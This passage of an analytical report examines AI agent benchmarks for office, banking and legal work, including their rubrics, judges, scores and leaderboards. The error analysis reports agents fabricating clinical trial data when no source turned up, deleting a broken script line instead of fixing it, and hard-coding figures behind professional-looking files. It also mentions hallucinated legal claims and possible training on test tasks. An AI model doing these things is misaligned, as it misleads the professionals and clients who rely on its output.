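Agents also searched inconsistently. On the same task, an agent might untangle a confusing email thread in one run and never open the mailbox in the next. GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent of the models tested in September, passing 56.3% of tasks in all four runs. Other models with a similar Pass@1 passed more tasks in at least one run.

The gap between Pass@4 and Pass^4 is wider in version 1.1 than in the original. Bennett and colleagues present this as an improvement because it shows how much agents could gain from being reliable. Part of the widening is arithmetic, because tasks that an agent always fails or always passes add nothing to the gap, and in January the best agents failed about 60% of the tasks on every attempt. A task that an agent passes half the time adds the most, with a Pass@4 of 94% and a Pass^4 of 6%. The gap should narrow again as scores approach 100%.

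### The rise from 24% to 82%

The best score on the original tasks was 24.0% in January and 30% in February. Claude Fable 5.1 led on version 1.1 with 68.6% in September. Later in the autumn, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* with 75.5%, and Gemini 4 Argon then reached 82.4%.

Constantin (2026), in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*, reported the release of another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, on 19 November. Mercor's scores by profession include this model and put an upper limit on the best overall score. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 86.9% in banking and 91.9% in consulting. It isn't among the top three in law, so it scored at most 74.1% there, and its average across the three professions is at most 84.3%. By the same reasoning, Gemini 4 Neon's average is at most about 83.4%. The best overall score is therefore between 82.4% and 84.3%.

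If the benchmark stayed the same, the 13.8-point increase from 68.6% to 82.4% came from new models rather than clearer tasks, apart from chance. Mercor doesn't seem to have regraded the earlier results, since Fable 5.1 still had 68.6% on the leaderboard that Gemini 4 Argon led. This is some evidence that the benchmark didn't change.

The causes of the jump from 30% to 68.6% are harder to separate. Clearer tasks account for part of it, but Bennett and colleagues don't say how much. Choosing 240 of the 480 tasks may also have made the test easier or harder. Running the same model on both versions, with the same settings, would be the most direct way to measure how much the changes to the test affected scores.

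Artificial Analysis' *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark* provides a partial check, because it still uses most of the original tasks. Its highest score is 59.1%, by Qwen4 Max, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash with 47.1%. Models have roughly doubled February's best score without Mercor's clarifications, which suggests that better models explain much of the jump. Some of that 59.1% could come from scattergunning, if the grading doesn't penalise it. The best possible score by current models on the original tasks could also be higher, because none of the leaders on version 1.1 is in Artificial Analysis' top three, and it may not have tested them.

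Scores are harder to compare with January's because the set-up has changed. In January, Mercor used high reasoning settings and allowed 250 steps per run. It now runs every model at maximum reasoning effort, according to its *Benchmarking methodology*. Release 1.1.1 of Mercor's *APEX-Agents 1.1* sets the limit at 100 steps, as in the leaderboard runs, and warns that results with another limit may not be comparable. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), which tests different ways of giving agents tools, gives a similar warning about its own APEX-Agents scores, because it used default reasoning settings and an older copy of the applications.

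Consulting's best score was the lowest of the three professions in January (22.7%) and is now the highest (95.3%). Clearer tasks may have helped consulting most, since many consulting requests depend on a definition, such as which employees count as ready for a training programme. Once an email provides the definition, the rest is mostly careful data work. A legal question can still require judgement after the agent has found every relevant file.

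Training on these or similar tasks could also explain some of the gains. As with the original benchmark, the tasks and gold outputs are available to download, and Mercor has no obvious way to enforce its ban on training with them. On its benchmark page, Mercor calls the entire dataset open source but also says that the full task set stays private. The company sells more than 50,000 other tasks from the same network of experts, so a developer could legally train a model on very similar work. Such a model might improve more on APEX-Agents than at actual office work.

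Mercor has tested for this kind of problem elsewhere by adding new tasks to public benchmarks. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, Sonnet 5.5 scored 86.6% on the original and 73.0% on Mercor's extended version, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 85.8% to 48.2%. The new questions may be harder, but that alone wouldn't explain why two models with nearly equal scores on the original ended up 25 points apart. Testing the top-scoring APEX-Agents models on a private set of new tasks would show whether they have a similar problem.

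## BankerToolBench: grading complete investment banking deliverables

Most APEX-Agents tasks end with a short message, so few are graded on a workbook or slide deck. BankerToolBench, which Handshake AI and McGill University released in April 2026, has 100 tasks that all end with files. Handshake AI is the business arm of a careers platform and, according to The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready*, places academics and professionals in AI labs to help train and evaluate models. Like Mercor, it benefits if labs believe their models still need expert help.

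### How two surveys set the task mix

Lau and colleagues first surveyed 129 current and former bankers about which parts of the job they would pay for an AI tool to help with. Only 10% thought existing tools met their needs, and 78% complained of too many errors. The researchers also interviewed eight bankers for an hour each. In a second survey, 193 current and former bankers rated a list of junior workflows by how often each came up, how long it took and how much harm a mistake could do.

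Lau and colleagues decided how many tasks each workflow should get by putting its average frequency and duration ratings on a common scale and adding them. The sum is only a rough guide to how junior bankers spend their time, which depends on frequency multiplied by duration. A daily fifteen-minute job could get the same share of the benchmark as a job that takes months but rarely comes up.

The final benchmark has 37 tasks in financial modelling, 30 in valuation and 27 in client and marketing materials. The second survey also covered managing a deal's timetable and due diligence (checking a company's records before a purchase), but at most three tasks in total cover these areas. The output includes Excel files in 86 tasks, and 36 tasks require a workbook, a slide deck and a PDF.

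Another 172 bankers, with an average of 3.4 years' experience, wrote and reviewed the tasks. Together with the interviewees and the people who answered the two surveys, they make up the 502 bankers that Lau and colleagues cite. The task writers had to base each task on a job they had done at their own bank and keep the request close to the original. They added some context that a junior colleague wouldn't normally get, such as the expected format and which data source to use, because agents lack information about a bank's usual practices.

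At least four bankers worked on each task. The bankers spent more than 5,700 hours in total, or about 57 per task. Completing a task can take a banker up to 21 hours. A managing director and a director who contributed said their firms would pay $50,000 and $96,000 a year for an agent that could do this work reliably.

The agent starts with a folder of input files. It can also search SEC filings, company logos, and a data room with share prices, analysts' estimates and accounts for about 690 US public companies. The data stops at a historical date so that the correct answers don't change with the market, and the agent isn't allowed to use the web. The data is tidier than in a live deal, where bankers often work from incomplete, contradictory documents. The agent also gets no comments from colleagues on a first draft, as a banker would.

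### A buyout model, from request to workbook

Fifteen of the tasks are leveraged buyout or credit models. In an invented example, a vice president asks for a model of a private equity firm buying a manufacturer and selling it five years later. The manufacturer's EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, a common measure of operating profit) is $100 million a year. The firm would pay ten times EBITDA, or $1 billion, and borrow $600 million of the price.

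The agent downloads the manufacturer's accounts and projects them forward, including how much debt the company can repay each year. It then calculates the buyer's return:

| Part of the model | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purchase price | 10 × $100m | $1,000m |
| Uses of money | Price + $20m in fees | $1,020m |
| Sources of money | $600m debt + $420m from the buyer | $1,020m |
| Sale price after five years | 10 × $130m forecast EBITDA | $1,300m |
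| Buyer's share of the sale | $1,300m − $400m of remaining debt | $900m |
| Yearly return | (900 / 420)^(1/5) − 1 | 16.5% |

In a sound workbook, a person types in only the assumptions, and formulas calculate everything else. If the vice president raises the price from ten to eleven times EBITDA and keeps the same debt, the buyer has to put in $520 million and the return falls to 11.6%. If the agent typed in the results (bankers call such values hard-coded), the workbook looks the same at first unless someone clicks on a cell, but it still shows 16.5% after the price change.

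Agents in this benchmark normally build workbooks by writing Python scripts. The scripts can put formulas into cells but can't calculate them, so the instructions require agents to recalculate the file in LibreOffice, a free office suite, before reading any results. Agents save the finished files in a deliverables folder, and the judge grades only what is in that folder.

### About 150 criteria per task

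The average rubric has 150 criteria, compared with about four in APEX-Agents. BankerToolBench's criteria fall into six categories: technical correctness, presentation, following instructions, transparency about sources and assumptions, consistency between files, and risk and compliance. Technical correctness has the largest target weight.

The rubrics grew this long because different bankers found very different faults in the same files. When committees wrote rubrics from scratch, they struggled to agree, and similar tasks ended up with different criteria. Lau and colleagues therefore gave the committees drafts written by an AI model, a target weight for each category, and templates for common tasks. The template for buyout rubrics, for instance, has blanks for key values such as EBITDA and debt.

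Each criterion has a weight of 1, 3, 5 or 10, and 10 marks a critical requirement. The score for a task is the weighted share of criteria that the output meets:

Score = 100 × Σ(wᵢ × pᵢ) / Σwᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and pᵢ is 1 if the output meets it and 0 if it doesn't. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. An invented rubric of typical length might look like this:

| Weight | Number of criteria | Points available |
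| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 20 | 200 |
| 5 | 40 | 200 |
| 3 | 50 | 150 |
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 150 | 590 |

A buyout workbook that fails only one criterion, the critical requirement that sources of money equal uses, would score 580 / 590, or 98.3%, though no bank could send it to a client. A workbook with a sound model that fails all 40 of the lightest criteria, because its tab names and colours are wrong, would score 93.2%. An analyst could fix the second workbook in an hour, while the first might need rebuilding.

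### A judge that opens the spreadsheet

The judge, called Gandalf, is itself an agent. It runs in the same environment as the agent under test, with the same tools, so it can open a workbook, inspect individual cells and run code on the file. *Gandalf the Grader*, the description published with the software, contrasts this with graders that first turn a file into text.

In the buyout example, the buyer's $900 million appears as "900" when the spreadsheet is converted to text, whether the agent used a formula or typed the number in. Only a judge that inspects the cell itself can tell which the agent did. In one BankerToolBench task, the judge, Gandalf, ran a script to count the formulas in the worksheet and found none.

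Lau and colleagues argue that Archipelago, the text-based grader used for APEX-Agents, can't verify such criteria. Even so, it was almost as accurate on BankerToolBench outputs as the grader that Dücker and colleagues introduced. Many criteria concern a figure or a label, which text conversion preserves. The criterion on formulas is only one of about 150, though it carries a weight of 10.

To test the judge, Gandalf, two bankers separately graded 1,356 criteria from 13 tasks, and a third settled their disagreements. Gandalf, running on Gemini 3 Flash, matched the final verdicts 88.2% of the time. The two bankers agreed with each other 84.6% of the time, which Lau and colleagues take as a sign that Gandalf is as reliable as a trained person. Gandalf's score is more closely comparable to how often each banker matched the final verdicts, which was 90.9% for one and 85.8% for the other. However,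 the bankers had an advantage because their own grades helped determine those verdicts.

The judge's mistakes mostly favour the agent. It rejected about 7% of the criteria that the bankers considered met and accepted about 19% of those they considered unmet. For criteria on following instructions, it accepted almost 40% of the unmet ones. If the overall error rates hold across the benchmark, an agent that scores 58% actually meets about 53% of the criteria.

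### Two graded workbooks

One published task concerns a merger in which the defence company Raytheon (RTX) would buy its rival General Dynamics. The vice president wants to know whether the deal would raise RTX's earnings per share, which bankers call accretion, or lower them, which they call dilution. The banker who wrote the task calculated a rise of 14.5%, while an agent using GPT-5.4 calculated 15.2%.

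A test that checked only this figure, with a tolerance of 5%, would have passed the agent, but BankerToolBench gave it 54 out of 100. RTX's balance sheet didn't balance because the agent had left out $1,802 million of minority interest (the part of RTX's subsidiaries that belongs to outside investors). The agent had also typed in net income instead of calculating it. A senior banker would have noticed the imbalance on opening the balance sheet.

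The other task is a discounted cash flow valuation of Uber at the end of 2024. An agent using Claude Opus 4.6 scored 44. Its workbook contained no formulas and valued the business at $174.7 billion, while the rubric required a value within 5% of $84.5 billion.

The failure on value is less clear-cut than the missing formulas, because the request sets the discount rate at 12% and the final sale price at 15 times EBITDA but doesn't specify how fast revenue or costs should grow. The banker assumed revenue would grow 7% a year and costs 6%, which gives an EBITDA of $9.8 billion in 2031. The agent forecast faster growth and wider margins, and got $20.0 billion. Most of the valuation comes from multiplying that figure by 15, so the different forecasts explain most of the gap between the two valuations.

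Uber's revenue had grown by 18% in 2024, and at the share price given in the request the company had a market value of roughly $170 billion. The agent's forecast may have been optimistic, but the banker's wasn't the only reasonable one. Unless the input files supplied the growth rates, this criterion partly tests whether an agent happens to choose the same forecast as the banker. Mercor revised APEX-Agents to remove this kind of problem. Lau and colleagues deliberately leave some assumptions to the agent, as a senior banker would. This is realistic but hard to combine with a single target value.

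The tolerance does cover smaller differences in method. The banker's figures imply a discount period of 6.5 years for the final sale price. Many bankers would use seven, since the sale takes place at the end of the last year. That would lower the valuation by 4.6%, just inside the limit.

### The results of April 2026

Lau and colleagues ran nine models three times on every task, using the open-source harness OpenCode. Newer models have since replaced the leading ones.

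| Model | Score | Tool calls that failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.1 | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.1 | 2.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.6 | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.2 | 3.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 52.3 | 4.0% |
| GLM 5 | 46.8 | 5.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 42.6 | 7.0% |
| Grok 4 | 31.4 | 7.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.4 | 12.0% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were the first models from their developers with public evidence of tuning for investment banking. GPT-5.4 ranked first, but Opus 4.6 scored less than a point higher than its predecessor. Averaged over all nine models, scores were lowest on capitalisation tables (34.4), which list a company's debt and shares, and merger models (35.2). They were highest on lists of possible buyers or targets (57.5). Each of these three groups has only three to six tasks.

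To learn what a score means to a banker, Lau and colleagues also had 21 bankers rate outputs from GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 on a five-point scale from "unusable" to "sendable as-is". None of the 172 ratings was "sendable as-is". The Decoder reports that more than half of the bankers would still use the output as a starting point. Most of the 502 bankers involved only answered a survey or helped to build the tasks, although The Decoder's headline describes 500 bankers reviewing the outputs.

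The researchers then chose 80 as the passing score because it best separated outputs needing at most light edits from the rest. GPT-5.4 reached this score on 16% of tasks in a single run, and on 13% in all three runs. Nearly half of the models passed no more than 4% of tasks.

Lau and colleagues interpret the pass rate as the share of outputs that are nearly good enough to send, but their evidence for this is fairly weak. Outputs above the threshold of 80 were 3.35 times as likely to get one of the top two ratings as outputs below it. If bankers accepted 10% of the outputs below the threshold, for instance, they would have accepted only about a third of those above it. The researchers chose the threshold using the same ratings, which tends to make it look more accurate than it is. But a second banker's opinion was hardly a better guide, since an output that one banker accepted was 3.68 times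 as likely to be acceptable to another.

On the strictest measure, which requires an output to meet every critical criterion, GPT-5.4 passed only 2% of tasks and no other model passed more than 1%. The judge's mistakes explain some of these failures. If a rubric has 20 critical criteria and the judge wrongly rejects 7% of those that an output meets, a perfect workbook would pass less than a quarter of the time, though still far more often than GPT-5.4 did.

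### Where the agents went wrong

Hard-coded values were the biggest problem for the two Claude models. Their files looked professional, and Opus 4.6 had the highest presentation score of any model (63%), but most of the key values in its spreadsheets were typed in rather than calculated with formulas. GPT-5.4 sometimes did the same. One of its workbooks, which modeled the software company Datadog buying its competitor PagerDuty, scored 22. The agent wrote a function for inserting Excel formulas but never used it. It did the calculations in Python and pasted in the results, so changing the purchase price had no effect on anything else in the workbook.

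People can also miss the absence of formulas. In a blind test, bankers compared 30 pairs of outputs from GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. Leaving out ties, their overall preference matched the benchmark's ranking 75.9% of the time, but their preference on formatting matched it only 51.7% of the time, which is about chance. When questioned afterwards, many admitted that they hadn't checked whether the key cells contained formulas, a step that a long rubric ensures.

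To find out where runs went wrong, Lau and colleagues used an AI model to identify the first clear mistake in each failed run by GPT-5.4, then sorted the mistakes into four types:

| Type of mistake | Share | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code and formulas | 41% | A script for a one-page summary of Zoom crashed on a command that doesn't exist, and the agent deleted the line instead of fixing it |
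| Reasoning | 27% | The agent added $75 million of cost savings to revenue |
| Finding data | 18% | The agent repeated a failed request for company filings, then gave up with one document out of five |
| Invented data | 13% | The agent found no filings for a drug developer and made up clinical trial results |

Invented data is the least common type and probably the most dangerous, because a made-up trial result is harder to spot than a table without borders. The agent had noted that it needed a better source for the drug. It searched for one, found nothing, and filled in the figures anyway. A banker short of time might not check a number for a little-known drug before sending it to a client.

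Lau and colleagues also single out inconsistency between files as a major obstacle. In one pitch book, two consecutive slides gave a company's annual revenue as $189.5 billion and $201.0 billion. But GPT-5.4 did better on consistency, where it met 66% of the criteria, than on technical correctness (57%) or transparency (53%). The judge was somewhat lenient on consistency, accepting 23% of the unmet criteria, but the scores still suggest that building a correct financial model was at least as hard as keeping the files consistent.

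### More detailed requests and other harnesses

One explanation for the low scores is that the models didn't know how bankers do things. To test this, Lau and colleagues asked the task authors to add banking knowledge (such as definitions, conventions and usual ways of reasoning) and guidance on layout and labels to their requests. Both raised scores significantly.

This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. The people who added the information had also helped write the tasks and rubrics, so some of it probably revealed what the judge would check. This is especially likely for the guidance on layout, since many criteria concern layout. A bank could write down its conventions once and give them to an agent with every request, but it couldn't reuse advice written for one particular task.

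The choice of harness made little difference to quality. Lau and colleagues ran two models in three open-source harnesses:

| Harness | Claude Opus 4.6: score | Claude Opus 4.6: minutes per task | GPT-5.2: score | GPT-5.2: minutes per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenCode | 53.2 | 11.7 | 56.1 | 16.3 |
| OpenHands | 53.0 | 11.7 | 54.5 | 29.5 |
| Goose | 52.9 | 14.8 | 56.7 | 17.1 |

Opus 4.6's scores are practically identical across the three harnesses. GPT-5.2's scores varied by 2.2 points, and its cost rose from $1.10 per run in OpenCode to $2.32 in OpenHands, where the model tended to write one very long script and then spend most of its time fixing it. In TheAgentCompany, by contrast, one harness doubled GPT-4o's score. The three harnesses here are all general-purpose tools that let a model write and run code, so the results don't measure how much a harness designed for spreadsheets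 would help. Such a harness might, for example, block the model from saving a total that isn't a formula.

### Later tests, and Vals AI's shorter questions

Scores from other versions of the test aren't comparable with the April scores. *Evaluating Frontier Agents on End-to-End Investment Banking Workflows*, which appears to describe an earlier version with 175 bankers and eight models, put Claude Opus 4.5 first with 33.8% "success". In April the same model scored 52.3 and came fifth. The Chinese developer MiniMax later tested its M3 model on the public tasks, with its own M2.7 model as the judge. It also ran most models in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex. The change of judge probably matters more than the change of harness, because a more lenient judge raises every score.

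The 100 tasks are public, but Lau and colleagues have kept many similar ones private to check whether later models have learned the test.

Vals AI's Finance Agent covers a smaller part of financial work. Its research questions take a person about 16 minutes each, by Lau and colleagues' estimate, and an agent can do well without building a workbook. In Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology*, Claude Fable 5.2 led version 2.1 on 19 November 2026 with 69.5%, followed by Gemini 4 Neon with 68.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 67.9%.

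The top eight models score within 2.3 points of each other, but their costs vary widely. Fable 5.2 costs $4.83 per question, while Inkling 2 Small, in sixth place with 67.5%, costs $0.18. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models, ranks only 27th with 60.8% and costs $7.98 per question. For this kind of research, a bank would gain little from paying for the most expensive model.

Scores also depend on the version of the test. In late October, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Muse Spark Open scored 61.4% and 61.3% on Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026). On version 2.1, which replaced it, they score 65.8% and 60.7%.

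## Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark: passing only when every criterion is met

Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) gives an agent credit for a task only if it meets every criterion, whereas BankerToolBench gives credit for each criterion met. A typical LAB task has about sixty criteria. Harvey released LAB on 6 May 2026 with 1,250 tasks in 24 areas of law, including mergers, tax, data privacy and litigation. In June, *Extending Harvey's Legal Agent Bench to In-House Contracting* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) added 500 tasks on the contracts that companies' own lawyers handle. Mercor's *Harvey LAB* page now lists 1,749 tasks and more than 100,000 criteria.

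### A short request and a closed folder

Each task imitates a partner at a large law firm giving work to an associate, a more junior lawyer. The request averages 50 words and states what the partner needs without explaining how to present it. The agent gets a folder for one client matter, which can hold contracts, emails, firm templates and internal memos, some of them irrelevant. It must use this material to produce a finished document, such as a memo, a court filing or a redline (a contract marked with proposed insertions and deletions).

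As in APEX-Agents, the folder is complete and the agent has no web access, so LAB hardly tests legal research.

Harvey's harness gives agents six tools to read, search, write and edit files and run commands, plus instructions for producing Word, PowerPoint and Excel files. In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), reading files and running commands made up 93% of tool calls. Agents rarely used the text search tool, which doesn't work well on Word files.

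### Nine issues in a $458 million acquisition

In LAB's best-known task, a buyer wants to acquire all the shares of a fictional company, Crestview Software Solutions, for $458 million. In the published version, *Analyze Change of Control Provisions Across Target's Material Contracts*, the agent is asked for a comprehensive report on the change-of-control and assignment provisions in the data room, the folder of documents that a seller opens to a buyer. The request is only 24 words long, plus a file name for the output. The agent receives 19 Word files, including eight material contracts, an excerpt from an annual report and a deferred pay plan that may not matter.

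An assignment clause restricts a company from transferring a contract. Buying the company's shares usually doesn't trigger it, because the company remains the party to its contracts. A change-of-control clause gives the other party rights when the company's owner changes. The agent has to check each clause and its definitions against the structure of the deal. The agreements define a change of control inconsistently, and the rubric checks whether the report reconciles the definitions.

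The rubric has 57 criteria covering nine issues that the designers planted in the files, with four to nine criteria for each issue. One issue concerns a licence from Pinnacle that stops being exclusive after a change of control. For an invented example, suppose another issue is a $40 million bank loan. Its criteria might look like this:

| Subject | What the report must contain |
| --- | --- |
| Trigger | A sale of more than half the shares puts the company in default |
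| Exposure | The bank can demand $40 million at closing |
| Severity | High |
| Action | Obtain the bank's waiver or arrange a new loan |
| Deadline | Ask the bank at least 30 days before closing |

Other criteria concern the whole report, such as those for the total financial exposure and the timeline of every consent the buyer needs. An agent that overlooks the loan would fail the five criteria above and also get the total and the timeline wrong, so it would fail seven of the 57 criteria.

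### Real matters, generated documents

Grupen and colleagues say they started with real client matters and split them into the tasks an associate would normally receive. But the Crestview deal is fictional, and they credit Julio Pereyra with building a pipeline that generated documents and scenarios so that Harvey could produce tasks at scale. They don't say how many of the files came from each source.

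The assignments are most likely based on real matters, but with most or all of the documents written by software. A law firm could hardly publish its clients' contracts. The Crestview files also look generated because all 19 are Word documents of 47 to 69 kilobytes, whereas a real data room usually contains a mix of scans, one-page amendments and agreements hundreds of pages long.

*LAB* (Pereyra and Grupen, 2026) describes Harvey's pipeline for an August extension, which is set in an invented law firm. Each matter started as a specification of about 1,000 tokens, with facts such as a two-year ban on competing with the buyer. The pipeline then generated 10 to 200 documents containing those facts. If Harvey made the original tasks in a similar way, the designers knew the correct answer to each planted issue before anyone read the files. However, generated contracts can also contain problems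 that nobody planted, and an agent gets no credit for finding one.

### Is every criterion essential?

Grupen and colleagues justify all-pass grading with the example of a report that finds eight of a deal's ten risks. They argue that such a report isn't 80% useful, because either missing risk could change the economics of the deal or surface after closing. This argument is strong for a client who acts on the report without checking it, because nothing in the report would show that two risks are missing.

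That argument applies to missed risks, but the rubrics also check severity ratings, citations and formatting. An agent that finds all nine Crestview issues but rates one "medium" instead of "high" fails the task, just like an agent that finds none. Two experienced partners could easily disagree about that rating.

The published request doesn't mention severity ratings or a consent timeline either, though the deal memos in the folder may. A good associate might include both anyway. The partner would probably ask for a missing timeline and have it within an hour, but a missed default clause could cost the client millions.

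APEX-Agents keeps only the criteria that experts considered essential, and BankerToolBench gives the critical ones more weight. LAB has long rubrics and treats every criterion as essential. Harvey could test its argument by having lawyers mark the criteria a document must meet before it can go to a client, then recalculating the pass rate on those alone. If the rate rose sharply, many of the current failures would be due to a lack of polish rather than missed risks.

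### Why 96% of criteria means 27% of tasks

On 19 November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon led Vals AI's ranking. It met 96.3% of the criteria but passed only 27.1% of the 120 held-out tasks.

Independent errors would give an even lower pass rate. If a task has 60 criteria, the average in LAB's first release, and the agent has an independent 96.3% chance of meeting each one, it passes 0.963⁶⁰ = 10.4% of the time. The same calculation for three other models also gives much less than they scored:

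| Model | Criteria met | Expected pass rate with independent errors | Actual pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.3% | 10.4% | 27.1% |
| Wonder Full | 96.1% | 9.4% | 23.3% |
| Muse Ember | 95.6% | 6.5% | 25.0% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 94.6% | 3.6% | 16.3% |

The failures must therefore cluster in some tasks. Some criteria depend on one another, as in the loan example, and some tasks are harder than others. Differences in rubric length also raise the pass rate. If half the tasks had 30 criteria and the other half had 90, Gemini 4 Argon would pass about 18% of tasks even if its errors were independent.

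Gemini 4 Argon misses an average of 2.2 criteria per task. If its misses came in independent groups averaging 1.7 criteria, it would pass 27% of the tasks. Groups could average 1.7 criteria if six in seven were a single wrong detail and the seventh was a whole missed issue worth six criteria. In that case, about one report in six would lack an entire issue. Checking whether the real figure is close to one in six would require a breakdown of the failures by issue.

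Pass rates can also rise quickly as agents improve. If errors are independent, an agent must meet 98.9% of the criteria to pass half the tasks and 99.6% to pass 80% of them. An agent that fails most tasks could therefore pass most of them after improving by less than three percentage points on individual criteria.

Judging errors have the opposite effect. Harvey uses two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and averages the pass rates they give. If a judge randomly rejects 1% of the criteria that a report meets, a perfect 60-criterion report passes only 55% of the time. At 2%, it passes 30% of the time. LAB's judges must wrongly reject a smaller share than BankerToolBench's 7%, since they reject only 3.7% of all criteria in the leader's work, including those it failed to meet. Even so, some of the leader's failed reports are probably complete, and a score of 100% may be impossible for any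 agent.

### What a reviewing lawyer would receive

If the judges' verdicts are correct, Gemini 4 Argon would deliver a complete document about once in four attempts, and the other documents would each miss about three of sixty criteria. If its errors were independent, only one document in ten would be complete, but the incomplete ones would miss 2.5 criteria on average. Its errors therefore cluster in fewer documents, which leaves more documents complete but makes the incomplete ones slightly worse.

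The reviewing lawyer can't tell which documents passed, so the 27.1% pass rate doesn't let them skip the review. If they are going to check every document anyway, the 96.3% is a better guide to how much drafting the agent saves. The review time depends on the type of error. The lawyer can catch a wrong date by comparing it with the contract, but to notice a missing clause they may have to read the contracts again, which is much of the original job.

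Omissions also become more likely as the number of files grows. The August extension has 9,288 files from 266 matters, far too many to read in full. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 met about half of the criteria, but their all-pass rates fell to zero on tasks that required long lists of findings. Pereyra and Grupen reported that the models mostly reasoned correctly about the documents they found but stopped searching too soon.

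Rubrics like these can also miss false statements. A report could meet all 57 Crestview criteria and still describe a clause that doesn't exist, if none of them covers that error. Thomson Reuters (2026), which sells competing legal software, argues that a score based only on pass-or-fail criteria can hide errors such as citing a real case that doesn't support the point.

Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* addresses part of this problem by checking each deliverable against the source documents for hallucinations (false statements made up by a model). A hallucination that would mislead a reader on a substantive point reduces the task's score to zero. Artificial Analysis and Harvey added this check because Harvey's studies with legal professionals had found that hallucinations were a main factor in which outputs lawyers preferred.

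Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the criteria, more than any other model in the top 15, but produced 1.68 such hallucinations per task and scored only 8.9%. OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 met 94.4% of the criteria but had the highest score, 20.8%, because it produced a serious hallucination only about once in 33 tasks. Hallucinations can increase even when overall accuracy improves. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model was more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but made up factual claims slightly more often.

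Agents can catch some mistakes themselves. In *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026), agents that checked and then revised a draft had all-pass rates 1.5 points higher on average, while those that submitted a draft without checking it had rates 1.2 points lower. These differences are large, given that the best model at the time passed only 7.1% of tasks. They don't prove that telling an agent to revise would help as much, since stronger models may revise more often.

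### Faults that only all-pass grading makes serious

Under all-pass grading, one faulty criterion makes a whole task impossible to pass. Harvey removed 17 unsolvable criteria from the held-out set and replaced a source document that didn't match its task. At 60 criteria per task, those 17 are about 0.2% of the total and would hardly affect a criterion pass rate. But if each was in a different task, no agent could have scored above 86%.

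Vals AI also found that the judges couldn't see tracked changes, the insertions and deletions that Word records in a document. If a criterion required the agent to delete a liability cap, for example, the judge couldn't reliably check whether it had. Vals AI fixed this and contributed the fix to Harvey's software.

Other repairs fixed failures unrelated to law. Runs used to fail when they exceeded the model's context window, and some files saved under a folder's shortcut name never reached the judges. Vals AI then fully reran every model. These repairs may account for part of the rise in scores since May. Vals AI also now averages the two judges' results for the criterion pass rate instead of requiring both to agree. This is more generous, so the 96.3% isn't comparable with its older figures.

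### Two leaderboards with different winners

The early results are now mostly out of date. Claude Opus 4.7 led Grupen and colleagues' first ranking in May with 7.1%, at about $50.90 per task. Harvey (2026) reported 13.3% for Claude Fable 5 in June. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 lists LAB among its tests of professional work, and Harvey's (2026) announcement of that model reports a score of 11.7% in early testing. By November, Muse Ember scored 25.0% on Vals AI's version at $0.12 per task. Mercor reports a top score of 27.4%, but describes its 1,749 tasks as public, so developers could have trained on them.

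Vals AI and Artificial Analysis both use 120 private tasks, but their scores aren't comparable:

| | Vals AI | Artificial Analysis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judges | GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7, Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Needed to pass | Every criterion | Every criterion and no serious hallucination |
| Leader | Gemini 4 Argon, 27.1% | Astra for Law 6.2, 20.8% |

The harnesses differ too. Vals AI uses Harvey's harness with improvements of its own. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) describes a simpler harness at the July launch, without Harvey's instructions for producing Word and PowerPoint files. That harness also required the exact file name, so an agent could fail for saving a perfect memo under a different name.

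Some models appear on both leaderboards. Artificial Analysis' figures are for each model's best listed setting:

| Model | Vals AI | Artificial Analysis | Serious hallucinations per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Muse Wonder | 23.8% | 10.0% | 0.89 |
| Qwen4 Max | 21.3% | 9.4% | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18.3% | 9.4% | 0.74 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.3% | 15.0% | 0.06 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.75 |

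The hallucination check could explain much of the difference. If Muse Wonder's hallucinations were spread randomly across its outputs, about 41% of the outputs would have none. That would reduce its score from 23.8% to 9.8%, close to its actual score of 10.0%. GPT-6.2 Astra rarely hallucinates, and its two scores are almost the same. But Qwen4 Max's score drops more than its hallucinations would predict, and Claude Fable 5.2 does slightly better under the stricter rule, so the judges and harness must matter as well.

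The leading scores are based on 120 tasks and have a margin of error of about eight points either way, so Gemini 4 Argon isn't clearly ahead of the next few models. Scores for single areas of law are much noisier because the private set has only five tasks per area, and one task changes a score by 20 points. LawNext, a legal technology news site, suggests that firms could ask vendors for their results in specific practice areas, but those results would be just as noisy.

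The same problem weakens Harvey's finding in May that different models led in different groups of practice areas. GPT-5.5 led one of the three groups but passed only 2.1% of all tasks, which is two or three tasks if the set already had 120 then.

### Contracts that go back and forth

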